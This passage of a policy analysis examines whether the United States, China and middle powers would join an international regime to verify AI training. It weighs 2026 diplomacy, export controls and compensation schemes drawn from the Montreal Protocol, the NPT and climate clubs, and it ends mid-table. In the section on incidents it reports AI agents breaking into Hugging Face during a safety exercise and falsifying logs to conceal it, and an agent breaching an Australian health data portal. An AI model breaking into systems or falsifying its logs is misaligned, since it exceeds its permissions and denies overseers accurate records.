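Neither the United States nor China has had to vote on an AI training regime, so the evidence of their positions consists of speeches, interviews and summit statements, not decisions like the Senate's votes on Kyoto and the test ban. American officials mostly describe how limits would harm their country, while Chinese officials mostly talk about the harm American restrictions do to China. Official statements do not reliably show what a government privately believes, since Russia's leaders changed their account of what Kyoto would cost within a year.

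### The United States

On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council discussed AI and international security. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told it that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a global system of control, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. (The Trump administration now calls AI "superintelligence", or SI.) Kratsios argued that each country's own representatives should make its rules. He also warned against letting international dialogue drift towards global governance, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

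That rules out an international inspectorate with power over American developers, though not necessarily mutual inspections like those under START. But President Trump has objected to that kind of openness too. After meeting President Xi Jinping in Washington in September, he said he did not want to share American work with China. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). This is close to what Daley expects of a leader that hopes to keep a large lead.

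Trump has also spoken about the forgone gain, telling a reporter in November that he was open to reasonable regulation, but not if it would destroy "trillions of dollars of value", as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*. He appears to see little value in reducing the risk. At the UN General Assembly he mocked warnings that AI could kill everyone. In Shenzhen in November, according to VOA, he called the technology "almost completely good", though he said it had some bad elements that people have to watch.

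In the invented example, the leader loses 35 when a regime cuts the yearly risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. If its president thought the cut was only a tenth of a point, the value of the lower risk would fall from 100 to 10, and the loss would grow to 125. A president who held that view would refuse to join even if inspections cost nothing and revealed nothing. If Trump's public remarks reflect what he thinks, better verification technology would therefore not be enough to change the American position.

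American officials also fear falling behind. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the country's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), an article on Senator Jim Banks's website. In September, Trump described calls for his government to slow AI development as a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. The fear of falling behind is a good objection to the United States slowing down alone. A limit that bound both countries would answer it, provided Washington believed it could detect Chinese cheating.

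The Senate would be a further obstacle to a treaty, which would need 67 votes if all 100 senators took part. Senator Banks has expressed concern that China is eroding the American lead. Some members of Congress want much stricter limits than any the president has considered. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA, but the House does not vote on treaties. A president can make less formal agreements without the Senate, and everything Washington has agreed with Beijing on AI in 2026 is of that kind.

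### China

China's public position is much more favourable to international rules. At the Security Council, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. At the White House the day after Fu spoke, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

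None of these statements commits China to a cap on its own training runs or to admitting foreign inspectors. A government can support oversight in general and still reject every version that applies to its own data centres. China may also prefer the UN partly because it has a veto in the Security Council and many partners in the General Assembly. This is an inference, and Chinese officials instead say that AI should benefit every country.

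Their complaints are mostly about exclusion. Fu accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their technological edge, and said that exclusive groups of countries hold back smaller nations especially. He did not name the United States, but it restricts sales of advanced chips to China. China is describing harm that it already suffers without a regime. An agreement that left the chip restrictions in place would not reduce that harm, so Beijing might see little gain in it even if it took the shared danger seriously.

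The clearest Chinese response to such a proposal came in September, after Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay arguing for a global slowdown in AI development that would require cooperation with China. Amodei also warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world and asked Washington to keep its restrictions on chips and chip-making equipment. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

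Guo was answering a question about an essay that combined a shared slowdown with measures to keep China behind, and he objected to the confrontation. He did not say whether China would accept a slowdown that treated both countries alike. His reply suggests that Beijing would reject a slowdown designed to preserve the American lead.

In May, Bessent said that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). This fits the theory that a follower gains more from assurance than a leader does. But it is one rival's account of the other's motives, and there is evidence that Chinese officials are also worried about the technology itself. In September they published a third version of their national AI safety framework, which updated its classification of risks (Zhang, 2026, *China's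 AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*). China also warned the Security Council in 2023 that AI should not become a "runaway horse". China was behind then too, so the warning could reflect either motive or both.

### How far ahead the United States is

In September, Trump put the American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and added that some people say two. He gave no measurement to support this. Finke puts the lead at about seven months. KPBS notes that, by some measures, Chinese models are just as capable as American ones, and are often cheaper to use. Estimates can differ this much because people may compare the best released models, what customers can do with them, or the amount of hardware. Bessent, for example, was talking about chips when he said China was "probably many years behind".

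The difference between seven months and 18 matters for what a limit would cost. Frontier training compute has doubled about every six months. If compute alone explained the gap, a seven-month lead would mean that the largest American runs used about 2.2 times as much as the largest Chinese ones, and an 18-month lead would mean 8 times. A cap set at the Chinese level would then cut the largest American runs by 55% in the first case and by almost 88% in the second. (In reality, algorithms, data and engineering also contribute to the gap, so these figures are only rough.)

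A leading state can find a reason to refuse an agreement whether it estimates its lead at 18 months or seven. If it believed it was 18 months ahead, it could accept a long pause with less risk, because its rival would need longer to catch up. But it would also expect to learn little from inspections, which is roughly Trump's position. If it believed it was seven months ahead, it would have more reason to want a freeze that preserved its lead, but less time to react if its rival cheated.

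If China is seven months behind the United States, it may hope to catch up, and a freeze would mean giving up that hope. If it is 18 months behind and short of chips, an agreement that holds the United States back may be the best outcome it can realistically expect. VOA quotes Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, who thinks that China is close enough to believe it can catch up and that this complicates any talks.

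The size of the lead also affects how much states fear disclosure. In September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of leading American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as common practice. A government that believes its rival is copying its models will be reluctant to give that rival's inspectors access to its training code, whether or not the belief is correct.

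### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The table lists what these meetings produced on AI, along with a speech Bessent gave before the Shenzhen meeting.

| Date | What the two sides agreed or planned | Where the commitment appears |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May | A protocol on best practices, to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models | Reuters report of the talks and an interview with Bessent |
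| 24–26 September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents | White House fact sheet and a Chinese government statement |
| 10 November | An expected exchange of practices for testing models before release | Bessent's prepared speech |
| 19 November | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's interview with CNBC the next day |

None of these steps limits training, requires a state to declare it, or lets either side verify what the other is doing. The September fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes the dialogue as a way "to exchange views on risks and benefits". It sets a November deadline for the next exchange but no task for it to complete.

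The incident channel is the most concrete of the four, though much of it was undecided when the two leaders announced it. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that he expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI system accidentally carrying out a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy also interviewed by VOA, thought that an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country could be one trigger.

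Triolo also said that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on a threshold for passing reports on, and probably employ technical staff to handle them. A training regime would need national offices with similar powers and skills, so a working channel could make such a regime easier to set up. But each government would still decide what to send. If a Chinese or American laboratory had an accident and its government didn't report it, the other government would have to find out through its own intelligence.

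In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent added pre-release testing to the agenda. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Exchanging test methods would reveal much less than inspecting a training run, since each side could describe its tests without showing its models. It would also prove much less, because neither side would learn whether the other had carried out the tests.

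After the Shenzhen talks, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decisions AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA reports that no written statement released afterward included this. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported in more general terms that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control.

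The first half of Bessent's sentence applies to any military decision, but the second applies only to major actions. "Involved" could also mean that an officer approves each strike, or only that someone chose the targets the day before. China probably gave up little by making the commitment, since Fu had told the Security Council in September that humans should always keep the final decision in military uses of AI, as etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026) reports. The United States did not have to give up much either. Its armed forces announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to expand their use of AI and drones, and they can keep developing such systems as long as a human remains involved.

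Trump went further than Bessent in one respect, telling reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" and would work together on moderate safety regulations. That leaves more room for an agreement than his September remarks did, but he did not say what the guardrails were.

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened US restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the best Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was the H200, an older model, and that Bessent saw few Chinese orders even for that.

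These restrictions already let the United States slow China's training to some extent without accepting any limit or inspector at home. A regime would therefore have to offer the United States more than export controls do, by reducing risk further or providing better evidence about Chinese activity. The restrictions also make China's present situation worse, so an agreement that relaxed them would be more attractive to China.

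### The call by leaders of 20 countries

On 21 September, two days before the Security Council meeting, leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published a joint statement on AI. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway had organised it. The official text, on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

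- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

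The third request is the only one that mentions verification, and it doesn't specify what the institution would verify. This could be either the size of training runs or whether companies had carried out the tests they claimed. The thresholds concern what a model can do, not how much compute went into it. An inspector can estimate compute while a run is in progress, but usually has to test a model to find out what it can do, and by then much of the training is over.

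The statement is also not binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it creates no agency and sets no technical thresholds. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed it, but governments would still have to negotiate all the terms that make a regime burdensome.

The first signatories were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) names the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among those that did not sign at the launch. The first signatories included no permanent member of the Security Council and only one of the four middle powers that supply essential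 parts of the chip industry, the Netherlands.

The signatories' position fits what the theory predicts for states that would receive protection and give up little training of their own. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave roughly that reason when he said that the risks cross borders and effective safeguards therefore need international cooperation. But the signatories do not yet know what they would have to give up. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates might be less supportive of a rule that restricted the data centres on their territory.

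Not signing the statement is weak evidence of opposition, since it remained open for signature and some governments that had not signed want similar things. France called the Security Council meeting, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged countries to write common rules within the UN and strengthen oversight. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that governments must ensure AI is safe and promised to put it at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Russia was closer to the American view. Its deputy ambassador said that each state should decide its own controls and that any dialogue should be between governments and based on consensus, according to Shang and Tan's (2026) Xinhua report, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*.

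The European Commission's position may matter more than any one signatory's, because the Commission proposes laws for a very large market. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had already called on 16 September for pacing the development of frontier models, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

### What middle powers fear

In 2026, Anthropic extended access to Mythos, then its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. The government also restricted OpenAI's newest model, and later lifted both restrictions. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, treats the episode as a reminder of how much other countries depend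 on American decisions.

The article argues that a middle power's best strategy depends on how fast the most advanced AI improves and on the "frontier premium", meaning how much better the leading models are than free or inexpensive ones. Each variable can be high or low, which gives four scenarios, called "Chokepoint World", "Transform or Die", "Tiered Access" and "Adopt for Advantage".

In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. More computing brings dramatic gains, companies learn to prevent distillation, and the United States keeps its lead in chips, so the gap between American and Chinese systems widens. The US government then has the means and motive to restrict foreign access, and countries without a hold on the supply chain may lose access to the best models altogether. The article recommends seeking such a hold in almost every scenario.

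The two variables also affect what a middle power would gain from a limit on training. If the premium is large, a cap could narrow the gap between the models that leading states keep for themselves and those everyone else can get, which would improve middle powers' relative position even if it did nothing for safety. If the premium is small, middle powers already have most of the benefits of frontier AI, and their main reason to want a limit would be safety. Faster progress makes a limit more urgent in both cases, but it also increases the benefits users everywhere would give up.

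Middle powers could also use their markets by refusing to let a company sell a model until independent evaluators had tested it. This is a stronger version of what the September statement asks of companies, and governments could require it without US Senate approval or a treaty with the United States or China. If the tests cost $100 million, a developer earning $10 billion a year in these countries would have a strong reason to accept them, unless it feared that they would expose its secrets or delay its release by several months.

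However, market access has clear limits as a substitute for a training regime. A test before sale comes after the training run, and it does not cover a model that a company uses internally or that an army trains for itself. The threat to exclude a model is also less credible when the frontier premium is large, because the country would lose a great deal by refusing it. The June restrictions showed that the United States might withhold the model first. If cheap alternatives are nearly as good, the country can refuse more easily, but it has less influence over the most capable systems because its users do not depend on them.

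Middle powers also face the danger that the United States and China will settle matters between themselves. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would do this openly, through a council of two, and the dialogue and the incident channel are both bilateral. VOA reports that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal in Australia. Nothing made public about the channel would oblige the United States to tell Australia about such an incident, or would give Australia a say in which incidents count. Australia signed the September statement, which calls for shared reporting of serious incidents.

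China's diplomats present their country as the defender of smaller states on this question, and Fu said that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. But he was complaining about American-led groups that exclude China. A bargain between Beijing and Washington could leave the same small states without a voice, and China has negotiated with the United States alone despite supporting the UN. For a middle power that mainly fears a catastrophe, such a bargain might still be better than none.

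### Could a serious incident change the calculation?

McGuire thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. In his view, both governments see AI as a strategic advantage and will talk about accidents as long as the talks don't weaken that advantage. The record for 2026 supports him. None of the steps the two sides took covered training, and Bessent said explicitly that the Shenzhen understanding had nothing to do with the competition between them.

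Other analysts expect positions to change after a serious accident. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, speaking to VOA about military AI, predicted that fatal mistakes would recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". This is plausible, because in the invented example the leader goes from losing to gaining under the same regime if an accident persuades it that the regime would cut the yearly risk by 1.5 points instead of 1.

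The limited evidence so far suggests that AI incidents have moved governments with little to give up further than the United States, which has the most to give up. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. The September statement cites incidents of this kind as a reason to act, and Triolo envisions a similar break-in as a trigger for the new channel. But two months after the breach, Trump said the United States was not going to put on the brakes.

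That is not strong evidence about a real disaster, since the July breach killed nobody. A worse incident might also push the two powers further apart. Bessent told CNBC in November that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. The agents in the Hugging Face breach were American, which does not fit his claim, but an official who reasons this way would respond to a damaging attack by pushing for larger models sooner. Whether an incident made a limit more likely would depend partly on whom each government blamed. It would be harder to argue for racing after an accident that plainly began in a country's own laboratory than after an attack of uncertain origin.

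## Payments, exemptions and penalties that could bring a losing power in

An American government that expected to lose from a regime to verify AI training might still join if the other members paid it, offered it technology, gave it easier limits, or penalised it for staying out. This possibility is the main objection to the argument that a net loss for a major power can prevent a regime or end it.

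### Could the other states afford to pay?

In the invented example, a regime that cuts the yearly risk of catastrophe by one percentage point leaves the leader $35 billion a year worse off. The other three states together gain $43.5 billion a year, so they could cover the leader's loss and still keep $8.5 billion. If each paid in proportion to its gain, the follower would pay about $24.9 billion, the middle power $9.7 billion and the small state $0.4 billion.

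Payment solves the problem only if the reduction in risk falls within a fairly narrow range. If the regime cut the risk by less than about 0.96 points, the four states would lose in total, and no payment could leave all of them better off. If it cut the risk by more than 1.35 points, the leader would gain without being paid. Governments would have to negotiate the payment without being able to measure the probability it depends on.

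Most of the gains go to the follower, which is the leader's rival. If it refuses to pay, the other two can offer at most 12.5. Techniques that limit disclosure could narrow the gap. Halving the leader's loss from disclosure would shrink the gap from 35 to 25, and eliminating that loss would shrink it to 15. That is still more than the other two can offer, so the follower has to contribute something.

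China seems very unlikely to send the United States $25 billion a year, which Washington could spend on its armed forces. A leader that cares about rank would value the follower's money more than anyone else's, because the payment also makes its rival poorer. The follower would find it harder to agree to pay for the same reason.

A concession on another matter might be easier, as when the European Union supported Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization and Russia ratified the Kyoto Protocol. China could, for example, offer the United States reliable supplies of rare earth minerals. The state that receives a concession can also gain more than the state that makes it loses. If the follower lost 15 by making a concession and the leader gained 25 from it, the other two states would have to provide only 10.

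The middle power matters more to a cash payment than to the limits themselves. Without its 12, the follower and the small state could raise only 31.5, and the leader would stay out. In reality there are dozens of middle powers, and each would be tempted to let the others pay.

A payment to the US Treasury would not reach the developers that had cancelled training runs unless Congress passed it on. If the US government thought the cancelled runs would have given it a vital military advantage, it might not accept any sum that other countries could afford.

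### What the Multilateral Fund paid for

The Montreal Protocol is the best-known case of states paying others to comply with an environmental treaty. In 1987 developing countries used few CFCs but expected to need many more as their people bought refrigerators, and they had little reason to pay extra for substitutes. China and India stayed out at first. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund for developing countries. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

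Developed countries pay into the Multilateral Fund, which supports work such as replacing equipment, training refrigeration technicians and running national reporting systems. The budgets it lists run from $160 million for 1991–93 to $965 million for 2024–26 and add up to about $6.2 billion, though the new money was less because some budgets include unspent funds from earlier periods. For 2024–26, developed countries agreed to contribute $175.2 million a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. The Multilateral Fund's *2025* (2025), a review of that year, counts 286 approved projects for 101 countries, worth $138 million.

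Donors have recently become less generous. allAfrica's *Rwanda* cites a technical panel's estimate that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–29. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 the members settled on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new money. Yearly contributions will therefore fall by almost a third. A state that accepts limits in return for payments has to consider that the payments may shrink later.

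The fund is a poor model for compensating a leader. It moved money from richer states to poorer ones, but the United States is richer than any state that might pay it. All the fund's budgets since 1991 combined would also cover only about two months of the leader's loss in the invented example.

A more basic difference is that the fund mainly covers the extra cost of complying. The leader's direct cost in the example is only 5, while its forgone gain is 130. Engineers can estimate the cost of converting a refrigerator factory, but nobody can audit the value of a model that a developer never trained. The leader would therefore have reason to exaggerate its loss. If it claimed to be losing 43 instead of 35, the others would still gain 0.5 by paying and could not disprove the claim.

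### Technology in exchange for restraint

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered technology instead of money. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology, but many states without the weapons objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. American intelligence had judged several of the objectors capable of building a bomb within a decade. The superpowers began revising the draft in 1967, and Article IV of the final treaty promises "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

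*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) treats the nuclear treaty's offer of civil technology to members as a bargain that rivals in AI might copy. It cites a historian, Swango, who disputes this reading of the treaty. He argues that the United States had not committed itself to helping members in 1968 and was willing to share technology with some states outside the treaty. But a 2020 study by Gibbons found that the prospect of civil technology persuaded some states to join, once most major suppliers had made joining a condition of their help. The help may also have been dangerous, since several studies found that states receiving it were more likely to seek nuclear weapons.

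In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader and a laggard decide in each round whether to pay for research. A discovery brings immediate benefits and might be the breakthrough that ends the race. Research can also cause an accident that harms both states. The leader can offer a deal in which the laggard stops its research and the leader hands over one older, already tested discovery each time it makes a new one. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

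Whether the leader and the laggard keep the deal depends on the gap between them. In one numerical case, both keep it when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the leader is only one ahead, the laggard would rather race, because it has a good chance of overtaking. If the leader is three or more ahead, the leader would rather not share its discoveries, because it will probably win anyway. The stakes also have to be high. If losing the race does a quarter as much harm, the leader refuses to share at any gap. If the everyday benefits of research are high enough, they race whatever the gap.

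Sharing technology can sometimes stop a laggard from racing when cash cannot. A leader that pays cash keeps all its discoveries, so its lead grows until the laggard can no longer race effectively and the leader can safely stop paying. The laggard can foresee this and would start racing before it fell that far behind. The leader can foresee that too, so it never starts paying. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a race, so the leader has a reason to keep sharing.

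This bargain compensates the follower while the leader continues towards the breakthrough alone. It would replace a limit on both countries with a limit on China, and Chinese officials have said nothing to suggest they would accept that. If the American lead is only about seven months, the gap may also be too small for the bargain to work. The two countries could not easily reverse the bargain so that the follower compensates the leader, because a follower has little AI technology that the leader lacks.

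A leader may not want to share its technology. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) model two countries that divide their resources between arms and production. They find that the leader has reason to block a transfer when the technological gap is large, the countries' output is insecure, and the laggard can't make much use of the newest technology.

### Proposals to share the benefits of AI

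Current proposals mostly target countries far from the frontier. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes three things a frontier state could share: the resources for building AI, such as computing power and training data; access to finished systems; and money from company profits or taxes. The state could make any of these conditional on the recipient joining a safety agreement. Both frontier states have made offers of this general kind. In 2024 the United States pledged $100 million to expand access to AI in developing countries, and in July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The National Institute for Public Policy lists technology sharing among the Chinese proposals.

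A frontier state adds more risk by sharing chips than by sharing access to its models over the internet. A country that receives chips could train its own models with them, while one that receives only access could not, and the provider could cut off a user who misused it. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that when rivals are only moderately hostile, a laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Help that allows a laggard to catch up could therefore increase the danger that the regime is supposed to reduce.

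The safer forms of sharing also leave the recipient more dependent. Dennis and colleagues warn that a giver could withdraw the benefits once the recipient relied on them, or forbid the recipient to develop competing models. The American order that temporarily cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models in 2026 shows that this concern is realistic. Wiaterek and Snoeij argue in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025) that sharing "may mirror dependency" and is likely to reinforce the dominance of the United States and China. They point to global health, where poorer countries provide genetic material for research but usually don't get the resulting medical products.

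This criticism is strongest when the recipient permanently gives up something, such as its own AI industry, in return for access that the giver can end at any time. It is weaker for a small state that had no prospect of training a frontier model and would depend on foreign systems anyway. Such a state could insist on copies of models that it can run on its own computers. The giver could not take those copies back, so it would lose its main means of enforcing the agreement.

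Sharing benefits does not make up for the leader's loss. The leader would be the one giving them away, so it would lose more unless the follower or the middle powers paid for the sharing.

### Easier limits for the leader

The members could instead change the rule so that the leader loses less. Suppose they give the leader a higher ceiling on training, which restores $60 billion of the $130 billion a year it would otherwise give up. The larger training runs would add some risk, so the regime would cut risk by less. The table shows each state's net position, in billions of dollars a year, if the cut falls from 1 percentage point to 0.8 or 0.5 and all other entries stay the same.

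| | Same limits for all, 1 point | Higher ceiling, 0.8 points | Higher ceiling, 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | −35 | +5 | −25 |
| Follower | +31 | +15 | −9 |
| Middle power | +12 | +8 | +2 |
| Small state | +0.5 | +0.3 | 0 |

In the middle column everyone gains, so nobody has to pay the leader. In the last column both frontier states would refuse. The exemption brings the leader in only if the regime still cuts the risk by more than 0.75 points, so it works when the extra runs are valuable but not especially dangerous. If the danger comes from the very largest runs, as the proposals for limits assume, the extra runs are the worst ones to exempt.

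An unequal limit would also give the follower a lower rank than a common limit would. States have sometimes accepted lower rank, as Japan did in the Washington treaty of 1922, which allowed it three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. But Beijing's reaction to Amodei's essay suggests that China would reject a US ceiling several times higher than its own.

An exemption for military training, meant to satisfy a leader that fears for its security, would require inspectors to find out what each model was for, which a cap on all large runs avoids. It would also hide the runs that a rival most wants to know about. In the example, if the losses from disclosure and the gains from assurance both came only from military sites, the leader would avoid a disclosure loss of 20 but give up assurance worth 20. The follower would avoid a disclosure loss of 25 but give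 up assurance worth 40.

An exemption that brings in one state can drive out another, as Kyoto's exemption for developing countries helped drive out the United States. The Montreal Protocol reduced the problem by giving developing countries ten extra years to comply instead of a permanent exemption. A delay would be riskier for AI, because a country that trained a dangerous model during the extra years would still have it afterward.

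The members could also loosen the limits for everyone. This would keep the rule equal and be easier to defend in Beijing than a special ceiling for Washington. However, it would give up some risk reduction in both countries instead of only in the United States.

### Making refusal expensive

The Montreal Protocol had penalties as well as payments. It barred members from buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later from selling CFCs to them or buying products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer places to buy and sell these goods, so the pressure to join grew. A ban on selling AI chips to non-members would work similarly.

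Other penalties are unrelated to the activity the treaty regulates. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposes a group of countries that agree on a minimum price for carbon dioxide emissions and charge a tariff on all imports from countries outside the group. He tests this in a model with 15 regions. In one case the carbon price is $25 a ton, all other high-income countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to join. The figures are in billions of 2011 dollars a year.

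| Tariff on outsiders | United States joins | United States stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | +7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% | +35.5 | −8.6 | +44.1 |

A small tariff on non-members reverses the United States' decision about joining the club. Only $15.6 billion of the change in its payoff from joining comes from avoiding tariffs, while $36.7 billion comes from trade gains it would make by charging them on countries still outside. The club therefore attracts a large economy mostly by letting it benefit at the expense of non-members.

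Nordhaus runs the model with four carbon prices and tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no region joins. At a carbon price of $25 or less, a 2% tariff brings in all or nearly all regions. At $100, even a 10% tariff does not bring in every region, because cutting emissions costs more while the penalty stays the same. Low membership then weakens the penalty further. The United States joins in 70% of the combinations that include a tariff, and China in 63%. An AI limit that took away most of what a leader hoped to gain from its largest models would be more like the $100 case than the $25 one.

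### Could anyone penalise the United States or China?

In the invented example, the leader would join to avoid any penalty greater than 35. If the American loss in Nordhaus's model rose in proportion to the tariff, a tariff of about 9% would cost the United States that much. This is only a rough guide to scale, because the 35 is invented and the trade figures are from 2011, but it suggests that a large enough group of trading partners could impose such a penalty.

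The difficulty is political. Nordhaus assumes that nobody retaliates and that governments have changed trade law to allow the tariffs. The coalition would have to include most of America's allies, which depend on American military protection and, increasingly, American AI. They would be siding with China to force the United States to accept inspectors. In September 2026, 20 governments called for control of frontier models, but their joint statement proposed nothing like this.

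If other countries imposed trade penalties to make the United States join, Washington would have good reason to expect them to give up first, because until it joined they would bear the cost of a trade war and get no extra safety.

A coalition against China is easier to imagine, since the United States already leads one on advanced chips. But a penalty gives a state a reason to join only if joining ends the penalty. If Washington intends to keep its chip controls whether or not China accepts limits, as Amodei's essay recommended, the controls don't encourage China to join. A promise to relax them in return for compliance would encourage it, but relaxing them would also give China more computing power, so the United States would have to give up part of its lead to bring China in.

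Even if a penalty worked, a leader that joined to avoid losing 40 would still lose 35, so it would have reason to seek weaker rules or try to split the coalition. A payment of 36 would leave it slightly better off than before the regime and give it more reason to comply.

### Which remedy suits which state

A small state's loss is the easiest to offset because it comes mostly from the fixed cost of a national office, which donors can estimate and pay. At the $2 million a year assumed earlier, offices in 100 countries would cost $200 million a year, slightly more than developed countries agreed to give the Multilateral Fund annually for 2024–26. Members could also exempt states without large clusters from most reporting and still keep watch for new data centres, which would carry little risk.

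No single remedy is likely to repair the leader's loss, but several together might. Suppose better techniques halve the leader's disclosure cost, saving it 10. The middle power takes over the leader's direct cost of 5, and the follower makes the concession that costs 15 and is worth 25 to the leader. The leader goes from −35 to +5, the follower keeps 16 and the middle power keeps 7. Without the follower's concession, the leader would still lose 20. The package therefore answers the argument in principle, but it would be hard to arrange because the United States and China would have to trade concessions as rivals while each judged the same uncertain risk.

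Penalties are most effective against states that have no say in setting them. The unfairness is limited in Nordhaus's simulations, because outsiders benefit from other countries' emission cuts, and a region ends up worse off than with no agreement in only 12% of cases. Those cases are mainly in South Africa and Eurasia, whose economies emit a lot of carbon for their size. With AI, the states most likely to suffer would be those that wanted to build their own industry and had little to bargain with. A middle power asked to cover part of the leader's costs could demand a seat on the council in return, but the small state in the example has at most 0.5 to offer, which is too little to secure one.

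## Whether a regime lasts when a major power's interests change

Concessions that bring the United States or China into a regime still have to keep it there. Forming a regime and keeping one are different problems, because a member has obligations, working offices and partners that an outsider lacks. A regime can also survive in three different senses:

- Legal survival means that the treaty stays in force.
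- Compliance means that its members still do what it requires.
- Survival of purpose means that it still reduces the danger it was meant to reduce.

A treaty's legal status can differ from whether states comply with it. The Biological Weapons Convention stayed in force while the Soviet Union secretly violated it. The nuclear test ban treaty has never entered into force, but almost every state has stopped testing. New START remained in force after Russia suspended its participation in 2023, as Finke recounts, and has since expired.

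An AI training regime could lose its purpose while everybody obeyed it, because a fixed cap permits more capable models as algorithms improve.

### How a gain can become a loss

Suppose the four invented states agree on the package of concessions that leaves the leader $5 billion a year better off and the follower $16 billion. The table shows how later changes would alter those figures if everything else stayed the same.

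| Change after signature | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| None | +5 | +16 |
| The leader could now extend its lead further, so its forgone gain rises by 20 | −15 | +16 |
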